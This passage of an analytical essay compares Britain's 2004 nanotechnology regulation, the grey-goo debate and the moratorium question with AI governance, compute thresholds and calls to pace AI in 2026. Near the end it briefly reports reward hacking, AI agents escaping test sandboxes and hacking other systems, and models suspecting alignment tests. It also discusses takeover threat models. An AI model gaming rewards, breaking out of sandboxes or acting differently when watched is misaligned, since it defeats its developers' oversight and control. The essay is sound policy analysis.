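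The working group's recommendations on consumer products were somewhat better met, though slowly. In September 2005 the EU's scientific committee on cosmetics pointed out that the safety file on very fine zinc oxide, a sunscreen ingredient, was missing, and in February 2007 it was still assessing the industry's submission. In 2009 the EU adopted a new cosmetics regulation, which took effect in July 2013. Companies now have to put the word "nano" in brackets after nanomaterial ingredients on the label, and generally have to notify the European Commission six months before selling a product that contains them. This fulfilled the call for labelling in cosmetics nine years after the working group made it. The call for assessment was only partly met, because the Commission refers many of these ingredients to its scientific committee only if it has concerns about them.

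Amendments to REACH took effect on 1 January 2020, the month Britain left the EU. Companies registering a substance now have to describe its nanoforms and provide safety information on them, so they can no longer rely on data for the ordinary material without justifying it. The amendments kept the one-tonne threshold but gave the EU most of what recommendation 10 had proposed more than fifteen years earlier.

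### Clean-up of polluted land

The working group's call to ban the use of free nanoparticles to clean up polluted land and water had a different outcome. The main candidate for this use was nanoscale iron, which breaks down toxic chemicals such as PCBs. Trials in the United States and Europe had shown that it worked well, but there was little evidence about its effects on life in soil and water.

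Ministers relied on industry's restraint instead of a legal ban, although several contractors were interested in using the method. The environment department's review had found that the law on contaminated land would probably not cover land treated with nanomaterials, at least until scientists knew more, so regulators might have had little power to act if a contractor had gone ahead. The call failed outside Britain, where the working group's advice had no force. Maynard's 2009 figure of 45 clean-up sites came from a paper in the journal *Environmental Health Perspectives*. Some of these sites may have been trials, which would at least have supplied some of the missing evidence.

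The council also worried that without research, Britain could neither show that the method was harmful nor start using it, and might lose a good way of cleaning up contaminated land.

The working group correctly identified the gap in 2004, and regulators confirmed much of it within two years, but the EU still passed a major chemicals law that left it open. Some delay was defensible, since a definition written in 2006 might have used the wrong property, and nobody was known to have been harmed by 2009. But the one-tonne threshold is hard to defend on those grounds, because the objection to it required only simple arithmetic. The early warning had more effect on voluntary behaviour. Seaton thought that the mention of asbestos had made people who handled nanotubes more careful, and the workplace regulator issued precautionary advice without waiting for new legislation.

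### Compute and revenue as triggers for AI rules

Several AI laws also use a quantity as a stand-in for hazard, and they have a similar weakness.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold.

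Training compute, the total number of these operations, is easy to count, as kilograms were, and developers can estimate it before training starts. But just as a kilogram of finer powder has more surface, the same number of operations produces a more capable model when the training method is better. As methods improve, models below a fixed threshold will be able to do what previously only models above it could. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it tools or more time to work on each answer, neither of which adds to its training compute.

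AI regulation also has to decide what counts as new. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider, as a rule of thumb, only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Removing a model's safety training takes far less compute than that. The rule therefore treats the altered model as the same model, even though it may be much more dangerous, much as regulation treated nanoscale titanium dioxide as the same pigment.

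Compute is a better proxy for hazard than mass was, because models trained with more compute are usually more capable, whereas a heavier consignment of powder may well be safer than a lighter one. Compute becomes less reliable as methods improve, but unlike mass, it did track hazard to begin with. Mass did limit exposure, however, since a company that makes 10 kilograms of nanotubes can release no more than 10 kilograms. A developer trains a model once and can then run millions of copies, so the amount of compute used in training doesn't limit how many people the model affects.

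A revenue trigger, by contrast, reflects whether a company can afford to comply. That is a sensible reason to exempt a small business, but revenue doesn't measure how capable a company's model is. A well-funded laboratory with nothing yet on sale could train a very capable system and remain below $500 million in revenue.

The AI laws are also easier to correct than REACH was. The Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new law, and can apply the stricter duties to a model below it on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. In California, a state department has to review the definitions every year. These powers address the fault that took so long to fix in chemicals law, but they still depend on officials noticing that a threshold is out of date and being willing to change it. British ministers were slow to act in 2006.

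### Existing regulators or a separate law

Britain's approach to AI looks like a continuation of the working group's. A government white paper in 2023 gave existing regulators common principles to apply in their own fields and proposed no new AI regulator. In 2024 ministers asked these regulators to publish their plans for AI, a request close to recommendation 8. The regulators included the Health and Safety Executive and the medicines regulator, which had both found their rules satisfactory for nanotechnology in 2006. The EU chose a separate AI Act, although much of it works through existing product-safety law.

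The 2004 report supports the British approach less than it first appears to. The working group could rely on existing frameworks because they included chemicals law, which applied to a substance before anyone put it into a sunscreen or a paint. Britain has no equivalent for a general-purpose AI model. The medicines regulator can examine a diagnostic tool built on the model, and the financial regulator can examine a bank's use of it, but neither is responsible for the model itself. The EU's rules on general-purpose models do roughly what chemicals law was supposed to do for nanoparticles. Amending existing rules still makes sense for medical software or factory robots, because regulators with the right powers already exist.

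In their 2021 paper *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, Inga Ulnicane and colleagues considered what AI policy could learn from earlier technologies, drawing on research on emerging technologies in general rather than the 2004 report. They wanted governments, companies and civil society to share in decisions in a balanced and open way, and they wanted the state to reduce risks and mediate between interests as well as promote the technology. They also recommended international collaboration. The nanotechnology record supports this last recommendation, since Britain alone could not change REACH or stop clean-up work abroad. But collaboration did not make the result quick or complete, as the EU could have lowered the REACH threshold for all its members but left it at one tonne.

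## Grey goo, moratoriums and the comparison with AI catastrophe

The gaps in chemicals law concerned particles that companies were already making. Grey goo got more newspaper coverage, but it depended on machines that nobody knew how to build. The working group discussed it in Annex D of the 2004 report and advised regulators to concentrate on other things.

### From Drexler's book to Joy's essay

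The American engineer Eric Drexler introduced the idea of grey goo in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book is about assemblers, proposed nanoscale machines that would build objects atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Drexler imagined one in a bottle of chemicals, taking 1,000 seconds to make a copy. Each copy would also copy itself, so the number of machines would double every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion. At that rate they would outweigh the Earth within two days, but the chemicals would run out long before then.

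Grey goo might follow if such machines could feed on living things instead. Drexler gave it only two paragraphs and a note, but warned that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere in days. The discussion included AI from the start. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, quotes Drexler's statement in the book that both replicating assemblers and "thinking machines" are basic threats to life on Earth.

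Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, expanded on this in his 2000 Wired essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Physicists had once persuaded Joy that nanotechnology might not work. In 1999 a colleague told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical, and he came to expect assemblers within 20 years. Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines shared a danger that bombs lacked, because they could copy themselves. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and large facilities, whereas small groups might need only knowledge to misuse the new technologies.

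Drexler had proposed a defensive shield of nanomachines, but Joy feared that it might attack the biosphere, much as an immune system can attack the body. He wanted "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies, and pointed out that the United States had given up biological weapons. The assemblers he expected by 2020 did not arrive, but his forecast that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030 has held up much better.

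### The case against assemblers

The working group set grey goo aside for several reasons. Nobody was funding research on mechanical self-replicating nanomachines, and there had been no experimental progress in about 20 years. The chemist Richard Smalley had argued that an assembler's "thick fingers" and "sticky fingers" would prevent it from working. A free-roaming machine would also need a supply of energy and would have to withstand Brownian motion, the random battering by surrounding molecules. The only known self-replicators were living cells, which are very different from mechanical robots. The group found no evidence that such machines would arrive in the foreseeable future.

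The lack of funding is the weakest of these reasons. A 2003 American nanotechnology bill originally included a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's later name for what assemblers would do, but legislators changed the study's topic to "molecular self-assembly". The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes a trade group's explanation that scientists had no interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". Drexler co-founded the institute, so it was not neutral, but the quotation illustrates a real problem. If funders reject an idea because scientists think it absurd, the lack of results is not independent evidence that it is absurd.

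The lack of experimental progress is stronger evidence, because researchers could have tried something simple. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, made this point in the comments under a letter by Drexler. An assembler would need a tool that could pull a single hydrogen atom off a surface, and laboratories already had the equipment to attempt this, even if only once a week. Nobody had done it in the way Drexler proposed. Damian Allis, a theoretical chemist, replied that the lack of an experimental proposal did not make the idea impossible. Moriarty agreed, but thought this lack made forecasts of a working technology within 15 years hard to believe.

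Smalley argued on chemical grounds that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control a reaction, because it would have to hold all the atoms involved. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too thick to fit, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole reactive molecules in position, and the atoms in each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours without being held individually.

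Smalley then argued that precise chemistry would need something like an enzyme, and that enzymes work in water, where nobody can make a silicon crystal or steel. Drexler answered that his model was a factory, with conveyors and computers bringing molecules together in a fixed order and keeping unwanted ones apart. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that the list of reactions that worked reliably would be "very, very short". The Foresight Institute announced that Smalley now accepted that assemblers could use enzyme-like tools. This was accurate, but it omitted his view that such tools could make very little.

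Drexler was right that Smalley's argument about fingers did not address his published proposal. Smalley's second argument was stronger, and Moriarty added to it. When a material is cut, the atoms at the new surface lose some of their neighbours and usually rearrange themselves, so a machine cannot simply place atoms in any pattern. Moriarty therefore rejected Drexler's claim that assemblers could build almost anything, but he did not rule out success with a few well-chosen materials. This matters for grey goo because a machine that can only make diamond from purified ingredients cannot use a forest as raw material.

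Energy and Brownian motion are also bigger problems for a free-roaming machine than for a factory, which can have a power supply and rigid parts. Turning the biosphere into machines would also release a great deal of heat. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), Robert Freitas, who studied medical uses of nanotechnology, calculated that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months. Faster ones would be hotter and easier to detect. The calculation makes Drexler's "days" look unlikely, though it does not show that grey goo is impossible.

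The comparison with living cells supports both sides. Bacteria have not consumed the biosphere in billions of years, but they do prove that something very small can find energy, cope with Brownian motion and copy itself. On the day the 2004 report came out, the ETC Group (2004), which campaigns on new technologies, objected that the report could dismiss self-replication only because it treated genetic modification as a separate subject. Researchers were already combining genetic modification with nanotechnology.

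That objection looks stronger now than it did then. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala and colleagues warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, so they could spread widely. Some of the scientists who signed the warning had been working towards mirror life themselves. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but the proposed methods are biological, and Annex D's arguments about mechanical robots did not cover them.

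### What the working group did and did not show

Annex D found no evidence that self-replicating nanorobots would arrive. Many participants at the inquiry's workshop went further and thought they were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). But Green Lib Dems' *Will grey goo take over the world?* reports that the astronomer Martin Rees, who became president of the Royal Society in 2005, thought that grey goo broke no known physical law. In 2006 the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size*, the American study that Congress had redirected, concluded that nobody could yet predict how well molecular manufacturing might work.

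Regulators could still reasonably act on the weaker conclusion, because an assembler would need many inventions that did not exist, and some of them would probably appear in scientific journals first. But somebody had to keep watching for those inventions, and ministers never set up the standing group on emerging technologies that should have done it.

Drexler himself had told the inquiry that grey goo was the wrong issue to focus on. "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a 2004 paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, described a desktop factory that could make another factory if someone supplied the materials and instructions. None of its parts could survive or copy themselves outside the factory. Drexler wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that this design would be simpler and more efficient than free-roaming replicators, so nobody would have a reason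 to build such replicators.

This answers the fear of an accident well but not the fear of misuse, because someone who wanted to cause harm would have a reason to build a replicator. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* had asked whether grey goo could come about "by accident or malevolent design". In *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), an account of the paper, Drexler accepted that runaway replicators were possible in theory, although nobody could build them with existing tools. He was more worried about competition between countries. He argued that parts a million times smaller could move a million times as often, making a factory so productive that a country could use it to make ordinary weapons in enormous numbers.

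Annex D did not settle that question, and it annoyed advocates of molecular manufacturing. In *Engines of Distortion*, Drexler (2005) complained that the 2004 report "twice misstates my views", and accused critics of discussing "obsolete scenarios" while ignoring research since 1990. The letter is too short to show which passages he meant. The broader complaint is partly fair, since most of Annex D's arguments were about the robots of 1986 rather than the factory that had replaced them. But newspaper readers were worried about the robots, so the working group could hardly have ignored that scenario.

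### The separate question of a moratorium

The ETC Group had called for a moratorium in 2002. The inquiry treated this mainly as a question about nanoparticles, which already existed. The working group would have accepted either robust evidence of harm or a consensus that caution required a halt as grounds for one, but it found neither. It also assumed that governments would regulate quickly where necessary.

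The condition about evidence had a weakness that became clear later. Scientists need funding to find robust evidence of harm, and ministers declined to fund the research centre. The shortage of research made a moratorium harder to justify, but it also gave people less reason to trust the products. The assumption about speed was wrong, as the long delay over chemicals law showed, and by 2006 the Royal Society and its partner academy were complaining that Britain had lost its early lead. Even so, rejecting a general moratorium was probably right, because regulators could restrict a particular nanoparticle or withdraw a product if it proved dangerous.

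Some advocates of assemblers also supported limits. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) discusses the argument that governments should block all assembler research as too dangerous. Freitas had earlier proposed a narrower international moratorium that would have stopped experiments with the dangerous design, artificial replicators that could forage for their own materials, but would not have covered factories.

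### Is AI catastrophe another grey goo?

The case for treating grey goo and AI catastrophe alike comes partly from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann. In *If and Then* (2007), he criticised a common pattern in writing about the ethics of nanotechnology. An author begins with "if this became possible", moves to a consequence that demands attention now, and has dropped the "if" by the end of the argument. For example, some writers started from the idea that if scientists could make people immortal, withholding the treatment might be like murder. They concluded that anyone who questioned immortality research today was already complicit in killing.

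Nordmann thought that speculation about nanotechnology and human enhancement wasted a limited supply of ethical concern. He also complained that authors confused what the laws of nature allow with what engineers can build. He was criticizing such speculation in general and did not single out the 2004 report. Richard Jones applied Nordmann's argument to molecular manufacturing in *Against nanoethics*, a post on Soft Machines.

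Nordmann used this argument against AI too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that any forecast for 2050 without human-level AI rested on a big assumption that might be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann objected that Bostrom was treating uncertainty as a reason to take something seriously and putting the burden of proof on the doubters. The objection was fair, but AI was a poor example, because human-level AI looks far less "incredible" in 2026 than it did to Nordmann in 2007.

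The philosopher Armin Grunwald gave speculation a larger role, as long as authors separate what they know from what they are guessing and do not present the result as applied ethics. Another reply is that a sufficiently terrible outcome deserves some preparation even if it is unlikely. This is true of any such disaster anyone can imagine, including grey goo, so it does not help us choose which ones to prepare for.

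Critics of AI warnings often repeat Nordmann's complaint about wasted attention. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, made the same argument without relying on nanotechnology. Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about extinction made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The experiments measured public concern, not how governments spend their time, so the warnings might still lead politicians to neglect present harms.

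Other researchers have compared AI with quite different dangers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. In 2023 they signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Joy had agreed that AI and nanotechnology were alike, but he thought this was a reason to worry about both.

Nordmann pointed to the debate on global warming as a better model than speculative ethics. People in that debate first checked whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it. Annex D's questions about funding, progress and mechanism can be used to make the same check for AI.

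### Annex D's questions in 2026

Funding is the easiest question to answer, because nobody was paying to build assemblers in 2004, whereas companies now openly compete to build AI that surpasses people. Xinhua (November 2026) reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* that the chipmaker's revenue was $115.8 billion in a single quarter, mostly from data centres.

AI progress is measurable too. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and counted how often the results were at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for its own model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). However, being able to do freelance work doesn't make an AI dangerous, and AI still struggles with some of the abilities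 that worry people most. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%.

The mechanism of an AI catastrophe is partly known. Companies train models by rewarding high scores, and a model can learn to get the score without doing what its developers wanted. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters (December 2026). Models are also easy to copy because they are software. Joy thought in 2000 that runaway copying on a computer network could at worst disable the network, but software could do little on its own then. Nobody has shown that a model can take the remaining steps, which include gaining lasting control of resources and defeating people's attempts to shut it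 down.

Drexler's reassurance about incentives is also less convincing for AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he suggested that developers could provide advanced AI as a collection of services for limited tasks, without building a single agent with its own long-term goals. This resembles his factory, which would provide the benefits of assemblers without letting them move freely. But companies have built AI agents because customers want software that can work for hours without help.

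The two fields differ most sharply in their founders' views. Drexler tried to calm fears of grey goo, while some of the people who developed modern AI are trying to raise the alarm. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, warned in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Forbes Australia (November 2026) reported both warnings in *'Sock puppets'*. Founders can be wrong, and not all of AI's founders share these fears. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed them.

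Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) took a position between these in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly and so set the pace of its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer and more open-ended ones. They mainly propose reforming institutions and making society more resilient. These measures would help with many dangers, but most of the reforms would come too late if Christiano is right about the next three years.

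Christiano, Hinton and Kapoor's group were not applying the 2004 report when they discussed AI. By the standards of Annex D, though, a regulator in 2026 could not set AI catastrophe aside as the working group set grey goo aside. Annex D's conclusion depended on the absence of money, rapid progress and any part of a mechanism, and all three are present for AI. This does not show that a catastrophe is likely.

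### Pacing or pausing AI

The dispute over slowing AI became much more serious in 2026. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

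In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

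The working group's demand for robust evidence of harm is poorly suited to AI takeover. There is evidence of some harms from AI, but the robust evidence of a takeover would be the takeover itself, and by then a moratorium would be useless. A more sensible condition for a moratorium would be evidence that developers cannot control their models, and that evidence is mixed. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that, in tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model suspects it is being tested, and the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version considered whether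 it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

People are closer to agreeing on caution about AI than they were about nanoparticles. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64% of American adults hold this view and only 8% think development is too slow. But this is not agreement on a moratorium, and the people who want a slowdown disagree about what to slow. The working group faced a similar disagreement and chose narrow restrictions, such as keeping free nanoparticles out of polluted land. Amodei also proposes narrow restrictions.

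The effect of a moratorium also depends on which activity it stops. Holding back a consumer product protects the public from its nanoparticles, but an AI model may be dangerous while its developer is using it privately. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A halt on releases alone would therefore not cover the situation that Christiano and Hinton fear most.

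The working group could reject a moratorium partly because it expected governments to act soon. The same assumption is risky for AI, because Amodei's plan is not law and voluntary restraint achieves little while competitors carry on. When Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

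An effective slowdown would need agreement between rival companies and countries. Drexler was already making the argument against one in 2003, when he wrote that failing to develop molecular manufacturing in a competitive world would be "equivalent to unilateral disarmament". Joy had earlier seen that an agreement to hold back would need inspections, and that these would be harder for commercial technologies than for weapons. Nobody had to solve that problem for nanotechnology, because there were no assemblers to inspect.
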